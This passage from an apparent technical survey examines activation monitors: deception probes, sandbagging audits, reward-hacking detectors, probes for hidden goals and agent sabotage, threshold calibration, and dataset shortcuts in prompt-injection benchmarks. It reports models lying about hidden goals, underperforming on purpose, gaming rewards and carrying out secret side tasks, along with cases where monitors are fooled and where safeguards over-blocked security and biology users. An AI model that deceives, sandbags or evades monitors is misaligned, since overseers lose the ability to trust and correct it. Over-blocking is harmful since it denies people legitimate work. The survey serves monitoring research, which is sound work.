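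Natarajan and colleagues tested how far this kind of probe generalises by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor explained more than 3%. Over ten test datasets, the original wording had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative had 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that choice used the test labels, so 0.797 is an upper bound.

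On MASK questions whose answers the model knew, the original probe's AUROC was 0.374, so it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. But when the researchers trained a separate probe on each dataset's own examples, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations separate the classes within each dataset, but along different directions in different datasets.

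Wording matters far more than the facts in the training data, so the researchers conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive. But the result would look much the same if the probes had learned to recognise particular instructions. The researchers' examples are consistent with either explanation. In one example, the prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asked whether the company had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because the answer broke with the role. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

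*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and had another model label the answers. A probe trained on these uninstructed lies classified instructed ones with a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) of 98.0%. The best probe trained on instructed lies reached 89.3% on uninstructed ones, compared with 93.4% for a probe trained on uninstructed lies.

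The gap widened when the probe had to classify the type of deception. After training on instructed lies, it correctly classified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions. The evidence comes from one model and artificial scenarios, but it favours collecting uninstructed lies for the deceptive class, even though they are harder to label.

### Features labelled "deception"

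If a sparse autoencoder has features labelled "deception", it seems a builder could monitor them without collecting examples of lies. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested this with a game in which a model secretly leads one faction and other players ask which side it is on. Lying is the easiest way to win. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played only two games.

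In Gemma, features such as those labeled "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy fired reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, and the model still lied about its role. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so steering could work on some concepts. These steering results don't test whether the features can detect lying, since a feature can accompany lying without causing it.

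Their other test used the features without relying on labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts offering a chance to trade on inside information, then compared each feature's average activation when the model made the trade and when it refused. These averages are class statistics, and the two groups were separate in plots of the activations. But the features that differed most represented quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A response that places a trade contains more of these than a refusal does, so a monitor built on these averages might detect trades rather than deception. The test also did not compare lying with telling the truth, and the researchers report no recall or false-positive rate.

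### Sandbagging

Sandbagging means hiding a capability, usually by deliberately doing badly on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a red team prepare five models and a blue team try to find the sandbaggers. Two models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were benign, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to cause false alarms.

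In the first phase, the blue team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and it classified one model correctly. Its deception probes, which followed Goldowsky-Dill's design, would have led to better guesses, but the team didn't trust them enough to use them much.

Cedar's probe scores were high across many evaluations. A later analysis compared the same model with and without the password, which is the right control. Scores were higher when Cedar was sandbagging, even after accounting for whether its answers were correct. In tic-tac-toe, however, the probe tended to score Cedar's correct play as more deceptive than its deliberate blunders.

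The probes failed on Oak, where sandbagging did not raise the scores. They also fired on double negatives. The red team had expected this, so it had trained Oak and the benign model Baobab to use them. A third model, Maple, looked suspicious only because the blue team had calibrated the probe on a small set of conversations. With a larger and more varied set, Maple's scores looked normal.

Even Cedar may not be deceptive in the relevant sense. The red team trained it to imitate a weaker model, so it may have learned to produce worse answers without representing them as worse. The probes detected something that changed with the password, but the experiment can't establish what it was.

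### Reward hacking

A model hacks its reward when it exploits flaws in how its work is graded instead of doing the intended task. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They converted activations from both into SAE features, reduced these with principal component analysis and trained a logistic regression at each layer. The monitor averages the probabilities over tokens and layers, and raises an alarm if the average is 0.5 or higher.

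They then tested it on copies trained on mixtures containing 5% to 90% reward-hacking data, with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers as ground truth. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across three model families. The monitor's average score generally rose with the share of reward-hacking data.

The training labels here are based on which copy produced the text, so every token from the reward-hacking copy counts as reward hacking, even in answers that exploit nothing. The classifier can therefore learn any side effect of the fine-tuning, such as a change in style, and its score would still rise with the share of reward-hacking data. A better control would compare honest and exploiting answers from the same copy.

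The timing also differed between models. During written reasoning, the score started high and fell in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen. Summarising all tokens with one mean would hide these changes.

### Lies that the text can't reveal

Models trained to keep a secret allow a stricter test, because the same answer can be a lie from one model and true from another. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models and used their written reasoning to check what they believed. One believes that the user is female. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

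A probe of Goldowsky-Dill's type had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 when prompts told the original models to lie, but only 0.52, near chance, on the trained models. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the ranking had worsened and the threshold had also failed. The probe was also at chance when a prompt gave an ordinary model the same secret about gender, so training was not the only cause.

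The researchers' own probe reads the model's activation at its yes-or-no answer to a question about whether it lied. The probe's score fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning.

Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained much better results on seven of these models. Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and includes games, pressure to lie and false reports about tool use. At test time they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", insert the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and subtract one of the probe's two scores from the other. This cancels much of the effect of the topic.

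The most flexible probe, a small transformer, separated false denials of a hidden goal from true ones with a median AUROC of 0.908 across the seven models and an eighth trained for the study. In one test, two models denied having the same goal, but only one of them had it. With the written reasoning removed, their transcripts had the same structure, and the probe still separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. This rules out topic and style as explanations much more convincingly than earlier studies did.

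The probe's results warrant caution for two reasons. A much simpler score, which compares the model's probabilities of admitting and denying the lie, had a median AUROC of 0.913, so the probe added nothing on average. The researchers also kept only lies that a monitor of the written reasoning had flagged, which may have left out the best-hidden ones.

The remaining failures raise the question of whether the labels are correct. On a model trained to do badly at mathematics, the AUROC was 0.63. The researchers argue that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when it denies having it, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the context contained an example of the behaviour. They may well be right, but their argument also shows how easily a missed lie can be reclassified as a sincere mistake.

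The researchers' own model promotes a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise users but only 2% of its denials to free users, at the same 2% false-positive rate. The researchers suggest that the model behaves as a different character for free users, one without the goal of promoting the provider.

### Sabotage by agents

The same FIBS probes monitored AI agents instructed to complete a hidden side task alongside their normal work. The best probes separated sabotage from innocent steps with AUROCs of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena benchmark and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors.

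The difference was larger at a strict threshold. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe at a 1% false-positive rate caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a text monitor built on Kimi K3 did. The researchers set these thresholds on the test data, so performance on new data could be somewhat worse.

Steps before the sabotage began counted as innocent, although the agent already had its secret instructions, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting those instructions. However, the agent's activations can carry information from its system prompt, which the text monitors couldn't read. This may explain part of the probe's advantage. On BashArena's long tasks, the probes also needed a question that specifically mentioned a hidden side task to avoid false alarms.

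One of the strongest probes computes the covariance of activations across the tokens of a single transcript, then passes it to a trained classifier. This covariance is not class-conditional, because it isn't computed across the examples of a class.

### One cluster, several clusters or many directions

Smith and colleagues point out that a detector can work only if deceptive cases have something in common at some level. They expect simpler kinds of deception to rely on separate mechanisms, and a model might deceive without any internal feature that stands for deception.

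The evidence suggests that different types of deception share a component but also differ substantially. Luikham computed the difference between the mean activations for deceptive and honest answers, separately for instructed and uninstructed lies. The cosine between the two resulting directions (1 if identical, 0 if perpendicular) was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, far above the 0.011 expected by chance. Natarajan and colleagues compared 16 kinds of deception by how similarly their probes scored the same answers, and found four groups. Six kinds, including evasion, exaggeration and white lies, were nearly interchangeable, while counterfeiting was in a group by itself.

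In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for the shared part directly. They trained linear probes on role-playing lies told by Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on other kinds of deception. The table gives the probes' AUROCs.

| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
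| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row used only about 15 principal components, so the role-play data did contain a direction that carried over. Ordinary training gave too much weight to other directions, which seemed to encode surface features of the role-play scenarios. Keeping the components with the most variance worked far less well. The language model chose components based on descriptions of their most and least activating examples, without any test data. This closed most of the gap on insider trading but only a quarter of it on sandbagging.

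A monitor with one mean and one covariance can miss most lies of a kind it wasn't fitted to. Suppose honest activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and one kind of lie has the same spread but a mean 3 units away. A Gaussian monitor fitted to that kind catches 75% of such lies at a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose a second kind has the same spread and a mean equally far from the honest mean, but in a direction with a cosine of 0.5 to the first. Its mean is shifted by only 1.5 along the monitor's direction, so the monitor catches only 20% of these lies at the same threshold.

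Even when the deceptive class includes every kind of lie, a monitor with a single deceptive mean and a shared covariance can miss many lies. It catches 28% of lies when there are three equally common kinds in perpendicular directions, and 55% when the three directions have pairwise cosines of 0.5. With ten perpendicular kinds, it catches 8%.

Giving each kind of deception its own mean and using the highest of the separate scores raises recall in the three-way perpendicular case from 28% to 62%, even with a stricter threshold for each score. But the builder needs labelled examples of every kind in advance. A new kind in another perpendicular direction would trigger the alarm only about 1% of the time, as often as an honest answer does.

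Good results from linear probes suggest that Gaussian monitors with a shared covariance, which are also linear, could work, but they don't show that the Gaussian formula would find equally good weights. The closest tests of Gaussians used one-class detectors, such as the one that raised recall on scheming in MOOD and those applied to quirky models. FIBS would allow a direct test, since its transcripts come from 28 labelled sources. A builder could compute the difference between the deceptive and honest means for each source, check how closely those directions agree, and test a Gaussian monitor on sources left out of the fit.

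## Setting the threshold and paying for false alarms

Harmful requests are a tiny share of traffic on most services, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

### When harm is rare, most alarms are false

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% FPR raises 90 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is true. With the same recall and an FPR of 0.01%, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 12 would be true.

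The same monitor usually loses recall at the lower FPR. If the scores of both classes are Gaussian with equal spread, a monitor with 90% recall at a 1% FPR has only about 46% recall at 0.01%. It then raises 46 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day.

### Using benign scores to set the threshold

The usual method is to score benign conversations that weren't used to fit the monitor, sort the scores, and set the threshold at the score exceeded by a share of conversations equal to the target false alarm rate. With 10,000 conversations and a 1% target, the threshold is the 101st highest score, because 100 scores lie above it.

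A threshold set on the same conversations used to fit the monitor can be far too low. Suppose a builder fits an unshrunk covariance to 8,192 benign activations with 4,096 dimensions. Their squared Mahalanobis distances average 4,096, but new activations from the same distribution average about 8,200. A threshold set on the fitting data would flag practically every new conversation.

A Gaussian formula needs only the mean and spread of the benign scores, which you can estimate from a few hundred examples. But the error from heavy tails grows as the target false-alarm rate gets lower. Suppose the scores follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. A threshold meant to flag 1% of benign conversations then flags 1.5%, which is tolerable, but one meant to flag 0.01% flags 0.24%. In the example, that is about 24,000 conversations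 a day instead of 1,000.

A builder can also set several limits at once. The first version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The system could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on multi-turn chats from the WildChat dataset and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It could also flag at most 5% of single-turn WildChat chats.

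### Checking a 0.01% rate

If a monitor flags none of 1,000 benign test conversations, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which is 30 times a 0.01% target.

Gao gives the minimum sample for certifying a threshold. If the true FPR were α, the chance of seeing no false alarm in m independent benign cases would be (1 − α)^m. The builder needs enough cases to push this chance below δ, the accepted risk of being wrong:

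m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, certifying a false-alarm rate of 5% takes 59 benign cases, 1% takes 299, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. These counts assume the threshold is set at the highest benign score, so one strange conversation can raise it enough to ruin recall. Leaving ten benign scores above the threshold would avoid this, but certifying 0.01% would then take about 170,000 cases.

A large service can collect that many conversations in minutes, and may not need to label them all, because if one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 30,000 contains an average of 0.3 harmful ones. Academic benchmarks are usually much smaller. When Gao tested monitors on data from the study of high-stakes conversations, only 69 benign cases were available for setting the threshold, so to meet the 5% target, the threshold had to be as high as the highest benign score. A monitor that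 combined activations with text features then flagged 0.7% of benign test cases, far below the permitted 5%, and caught 64% of the high-stakes ones. Some of the misses were due to the small sample used to set the threshold.

Gao also tested the monitor on agents that use a web browser. The calibration data contained only 23 independent benign task templates, too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate, although the activation monitor's AUROC was 0.874. Gao's procedure raised no alarms in this case, and Gao did not count the resulting zero false alarms as a success.

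### Alarms per step, per conversation and per user

A false-positive rate needs a unit, because false alarms accumulate over an agent's steps just as they do over the tokens of a long text. If a monitor has a rate p at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a monitor has probability p of raising a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in an n-step task is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, this is about 10% for a 10-step task and 39% for a 50-step one. Real steps resemble one another, which usually makes the figure lower. Without assuming independence, we can conclude from p only that the rate for the whole task is between p and np.

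The builder can avoid the assumption by taking the highest score in each benign conversation and setting the threshold from those maxima. *TERM* (2026), a jailbreak defence, calibrates its monitor in a similar way, so that at most 5% of benign sequences trigger any alert in 32 steps. If the steps were independent, this would be a false-alarm rate of about 0.16% per step. The 5% limit doesn't cover responses longer than 32 steps, since each further step is another chance to trigger an alert.

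For AI agents, one task may include several attempts. Gao regrouped the AgentDojo results into cases with different numbers of attempts, and recalibrated the threshold each time to allow false alarms on 5% of cases. A text-based monitor caught 36% of the cases with a successful attack when each case was a single attempt, 19% with three attempts and 5% with ten. The set of cases changed too (14 had a successful attack at one attempt and 38 at ten), but a result for one number of attempts per case doesn't carry over to another.

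The same problem affects comparisons between companies' figures. Anthropic said at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, while the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++ is a share of queries. The two systems also cover different topics.

When a decision affects a user's whole account, it makes sense to count false alarms per user. If a monitor flags 0.05% of harmless conversations and its errors are independent, someone who has 500 harmless conversations a year has a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in that year.

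### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies a method called risk control to whole sequences. At each step, an external verifier, such as a guard model, estimates the probability that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold, so a sequence counts as at most one false alarm, however many of its steps fall below the threshold.

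They compare two ways of setting the threshold. Conformal risk control keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit ε on average over possible calibration sets. If k of n safe calibration sequences trigger an alarm, the rule requires

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 999 safe sequences and a 1% limit, k can be at most 9. The guarantee holds only on average, so the true rate would still exceed 1% for about 46% of calibration sets in this example. The other method uses an upper confidence bound to keep the rate within the limit for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. An exact bound at that level would allow only 4 false alarms in the example, so the threshold is stricter and recall is lower.

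Both methods kept false alarms within their limits in tests on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. They detected failures earlier than a more complex sequential test, though that test sometimes detected more of them.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not recall, which depends on the score. The monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset using a verifier trained for the task, but less than 80% in another using Llama Guard. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the external verifier for mathematics with the model's own token probabilities, recall fell from above 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm rate near 30%. They did not test activation monitors, but risk control works with any score, including a Mahalanobis distance or a log-likelihood ratio.

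Both methods assume that the calibration data comes from the same distribution as the deployment data. When it doesn't, the false alarm rate can exceed the intended limit. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the threshold was set with 95% confidence that the rate would be below 10%, but the main activation monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.7%. The chance of a result this bad would have been 0.17% if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. Model updates can also shift the scores, so that an old threshold no longer gives the intended false alarm rate.

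### Adding a second stage

A second classifier can remove most of the false alarms if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it has a 1% FPR and 90% recall, and checks only what the first monitor flags. If the errors are independent, the 100,000 false alarms fall to 1,000 and the 90 true alarms fall to 81. About one alarm in 13 is then true, which is almost as high a proportion as a single monitor with a 0.01% FPR and 90% recall would give.

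But a penetration tester's harmless question may look harmful to both stages. Let r be the correlation between the two stages' decisions among benign conversations, counting an alarm as 1 and no alarm as 0. If both have an FPR of p, the share of benign conversations that both flag is

p² + r p(1 − p)

The table applies this to the example, with the same correlation among harmful conversations.

| Correlation | False alarms per day | True alarms per day | Share of alarms that are true |
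|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 81 | 7.5% |
| 0.1 | 10,900 | 82 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 30,700 | 84 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |

A correlation of only 0.1 multiplies the false alarms by 11. Correlation also slightly improves recall, because the second stage rejects fewer of the harmful conversations that the first stage caught.

The cascade of two text classifiers by Cunningham and colleagues gives a rough idea of how correlated errors are in practice. The first stage passed on about 10% of traffic, and the second flagged 0.1% of WildChat when used alone, so the cascade would refuse about 0.01% of traffic if the errors were independent. It actually refused 0.036%. This only hints that the errors overlapped, because production traffic differs from WildChat and some of the refusals may have been correct.

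The same researchers found relatively low agreement between their probe and text classifier on jailbreak attempts. This is evidence about missed attacks, and the two monitors' false alarms on benign traffic could overlap more or less than their misses do. A builder should measure the second stage's false positive rate on the benign conversations that the first stage flags, since those are the only benign ones that reach it.

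### Matching the threshold to the response

The best threshold depends on what follows an alarm. Let C be the cost of responding to a benign conversation and B the harm that the response prevents in a harmful one. Responding is worthwhile if the probability of harm, P, satisfies

P / (1 − P) > C / B

For a monitor that computes the log-likelihood ratio of two classes, with π₀ and π₁ as the benign and harmful shares of traffic, the threshold is

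t = log(C / B) + log(π₀ / π₁)

The last term is 11.5 when one conversation in 100,000 is harmful. The costs in the next table are invented, but they show how widely the thresholds can differ.

| Response | Cost if benign (C) | Harm prevented (B) | Minimum probability of harm | Threshold t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log for later analysis | $0.01 | $100 | 0.01% | 2.3 |
| Human review | $5 | $5,000 | 0.1% | 4.6 |
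| Refusal | $50 | $9,000 | 0.6% | 6.3 |
| Account suspension | $1,000 | $10,000 | 9% | 9.2 |

With these costs, the monitor with a 1% FPR would justify logging. On average, its alarms have a 0.09% chance of being true, just below the level for human review, and the weakest alarms have a lower chance. The formula also leaves out the limit on reviewers' time. At five minutes each, reviewing 100,000 alarms a day would take more than 8,000 hours of work.

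Logging has drawbacks beyond storage. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models to be kept for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. After an alarm, Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model instead of refusing. This makes false alarms less disruptive, so the threshold can be lower.

The formula for t also assumes that the log ratio is accurate, and a Gaussian fitted in thousands of dimensions can be wildly overconfident. It is safer to measure FPR and recall at each candidate threshold and choose the one that minimises

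π₀ C × FPR + π₁ B × (1 − recall)

Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted error of this form for Gemini, with weights of 50 for the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 for the rate of missed attacks and 2 for the false-positive rate on harmless security questions. Because these weights apply to rates, one missed attack can still count for more than one false alarm. If one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, the 10-to-1 ratio between the first two weights would make a missed attack count as much as 10,000 false alarms on ordinary prompts.

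### Who receives the false alarms

With a low weight on security questions, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, flagged 14.1% and 0.3%, respectively. At the probe's 6.7% rate, a security professional who asks ten such questions has about an even chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

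Complaints about Fable 5 followed this pattern. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, complained that the model rejected anything even indirectly related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post (Sizov, 2026, in Ukrainian on the news site InternetUA). Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for secure code was enough to get a weaker model. Fable's safeguards are separate classifiers, and nothing suggests that they use class statistics, but any monitor that associates a field's vocabulary with harm would cause similar problems for people who work in that field.

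Medical users had a similar experience. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because a missed case could be catastrophic and building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026, it retrained the classifier on data with more detailed exceptions for benign uses, such as interpreting lab results, and biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

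*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports further cuts: in early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. These figures count all blocks, so they don't give either model's false-positive rate. But Anthropic calls the new safeguards equally robust, and cuts this large would then suggest that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Those blocks also had a commercial cost. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

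The overall FPR can be low even when the FPR for a small group is very high. In the MOOD test described earlier, adding a distance score led the monitor to flag 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations. If Swahili made up 0.1% of a service's traffic, this would raise the overall FPR by only about 0.1 percentage points. The builder can instead limit the FPR separately for each language or profession, but each group then needs its own benign sample, with at least 299 cases for a 1% limit.

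Verified access can also reduce the burden. Anthropic lets cybersecurity and life-science organisations apply for models with looser safeguards. This amounts to using a different prior in the cost rule. If harmful use were 100 times rarer among verified users, their log-ratio threshold would rise by 4.6.

### Testing many prompts together

A monitor can also collect weak evidence from many prompts before raising an alarm. Suppose attack prompts score half a standard deviation above benign ones on average. A monitor that judges each prompt separately catches about 3% of the attack prompts at a 1% FPR. But if one account sends 500 of them, their average score is 11 standard errors above the benign average, which is easy to detect.

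*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies this idea to hidden states. A two-sample test checks whether two collections could have come from the same distribution. The method compares a batch of incoming prompts with a reference collection that contains no attacks, so it needs no harmful examples. It also identifies the activation features that differ most. On a set of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The jailbreaks fell into two groups in nearly perpendicular directions, one with elaborate scaffolding around the request and one with direct prompts.

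*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) monitors a stream of prompts for a new source of attacks. It compares each prompt's hidden state with examples from every known source to compute a conformal p-value, then combines the evidence over time. The p-value depends on how the prompt's score ranks among the known scores, so the method doesn't assume a Gaussian tail. A switch from one known source to another doesn't count as a detection, even though it changes the distribution.

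All such tests weaken when attacks are mixed with many harmless prompts. If only 25 of the account's 500 prompts were attacks, the average would rise by about half a standard error, too little to notice. Across the whole service, 100 attacks among 10 million conversations would be undetectable. Batches are therefore most useful when the operator can group prompts by account, customer or time in a way that concentrates the attacks.

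A test with an attack-free reference can also react to harmless changes, such as a new customer with unusual documents. The test flags a whole batch rather than individual prompts, so each false alarm may leave an analyst with thousands of prompts to search. An hourly test with a 1% false-positive rate raises a false alarm about every four days.

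## Changes in inputs and in the model

The builder fits a monitor's class statistics and threshold to one model and one collection of prompts. Later, users send new kinds of harmless requests, attackers find new kinds of harm, and developers replace the model. These changes affect the monitor in different ways.

| Change | Stored means and covariances | Usual effect on alarms | How the builder can notice |
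|---|---|---|---|
| New benign inputs | Describe the safe class too narrowly | More false alarms | The alarm rate rises |
| New kind of harm | Leave out part of the harmful class | Lower recall | Labelled examples of the new harm |
| New model version | Describe both classes as the old model represented them | More false alarms or lower recall | Stored prompts run through the new model |

A new kind of harm is the hardest to notice, because a harmful request that raises no alarm doesn't change the alarm rate.

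### How datasets become shortcuts

An ordinary test doesn't show the effect of new inputs because its training and test examples come from the same datasets. Suppose a builder takes harmful examples from one dataset of emails with planted instructions, and safe examples from another of plain questions. One direction in the activations represents harm and averages 0 for the safe examples and 2 for the harmful ones. Another represents email formatting and averages 0 for the safe examples and 3 for the harmful ones. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated within each class, the Gaussian score is 2 × harm + 3 × formatting − 6.5.

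On new examples from the same two datasets, this score has an AUROC of 0.995. But a typical harmless email scores +2.5 and a typical harmful question scores −2.5, so a monitor with its threshold at zero misclassifies both. If every request is an email, the AUROC falls to 0.78. Formatting then adds only noise, and a score that excluded formatting would reach 0.92.

*When Benchmarks Lie* measures this problem on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, which include password-extraction attempts, direct harmful requests, documents with planted instructions and ordinary emails. Merging two similar datasets left 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so any feature that identifies one of these 11 datasets also reveals the label.

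They trained logistic regression probes on all but one dataset, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this until each dataset had been left out once. The table compares the pooled results with those from ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing.

| Model | AUROC, familiar datasets | AUROC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
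| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the share of harmful-benign pairs that the probe ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Some of this increase may be a threshold problem, because the held-out figure pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe scores everything higher than the others, the pooled AUROC falls even if that probe ranks its own dataset perfectly.

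Error rates at a fixed threshold changed just as much. The Llama probe flagged 0.8% of harmless Enron emails when its training data included other emails from that collection, and 17.4% when it included none. With the same change for Mosscap, the largest set of password-extraction attempts, the share of missed attacks rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. The best threshold for the probability of harm ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

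### Shortcuts in features and raw activations

A classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from using either kind of monitor input, with 96.6% accuracy from SAE features and 89.1% from raw activations.

To find individual shortcuts, the researchers refitted a probe on SAE features, leaving out one dataset at a time. They defined a feature's retention as its smallest weight across these refits divided by its original weight. If removing one dataset cuts a weight from 2 to 0.5, for example, the retention is at most 0.25. They counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary, and other reasonable choices gave 14% to 56% on Llama.

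Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so a monitor built on class firing rates would treat them as evidence of harm rather than expose them as shortcuts.

Deleting the shortcuts doesn't solve the problem. Removing the 14 features changed AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points because other features carried the same information. Removing the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset lowered average accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points. Recall rose by 21 points on one set of email injections but fell by 34 points on a set of instructions planted in tool outputs, so some of these directions also carry information about harm. None of the seven standard remedies tested raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

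### A Mahalanobis monitor on unseen datasets

The same paper directly tests class statistics. It scores Llama's activations by Mahalanobis distance to a benign mean and a malicious mean, much like MLPM with a single layer. This method averaged 76.0% accuracy on held-out datasets, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression.

On the five benign datasets, the false-positive rate was 3.1% for the Mahalanobis monitor and 6.8% for logistic regression. The paper also gives recall for logistic regression at a stricter threshold, which allows a fairer comparison. The Mahalanobis figures are calculated from the paper's results for each dataset, and those for jailbreaks and planted instructions are approximate.

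| | Mahalanobis | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Direct harmful requests | 70% | 64% |
| Jailbreaks | 65% | 56% |
| Password extraction | 84% | 54% |
| Instructions planted in tool outputs | 100% | 88% |
| Instructions planted in emails, code and tables | 33% | 60% |

At a similar false-positive rate, the Mahalanobis monitor does better on every kind of attack except instructions planted in emails, code and tables. These attacks make up almost a quarter of the data, enough to lower the average. Most of the text in such a prompt is a harmless document, so the prompt's activation may lie close to those of benign documents. A trained probe can give more weight to the few differences that separate the two. A builder who expects this kind of attack should test for it separately.

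### Adding a new kind of harm

Holding out one dataset still leaves similar attacks in the training data. Withholding both sets of direct harmful requests at once lowered accuracy on them from 71.1% to 44.6%. Withholding all the jailbreaks or all the planted instructions changed accuracy by about one point, so the probe had learned little about either from related datasets.

Class statistics make it simple to add a newly identified kind of harm to the monitor. The Mahalanobis detector in *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) computes a mean for each new class and keeps the covariance it estimated from the original classes. This avoids estimating millions of covariance entries from a handful of examples.

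The estimated mean can still be too noisy. Suppose the new harm's true mean lies 3 Mahalanobis units from the safe mean. Using the true mean would give an AUROC of 0.98. With 20 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the estimated mean is typically about 14 units from the true one, and the AUROC is only about 0.67. With 2,000 examples, it would be 0.97. Projecting the activations to 64 dimensions would also give 0.97 with just 20 examples, if the projection kept the whole difference between the classes. RCS compresses its activations before fitting, which may help explain why 5 to 10 examples of a new attack were enough for it.

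Adding a new mean can also change the results for familiar inputs, as *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?* (2026) shows for images. The detector scores each image by its distance to the nearest known category, so adding a category can lower the scores of earlier images even if the network stays the same. The effect on detection in that paper was less than 0.005 percentage points, but a safety monitor's benign scores still need checking after each addition.

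### What model updates do to ranking

A model update changes the activations even if the prompts stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small models, froze them, and tested them after 12 kinds of update. After quantisation, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA (which trains small additions to the weights) or its variants caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of cases.

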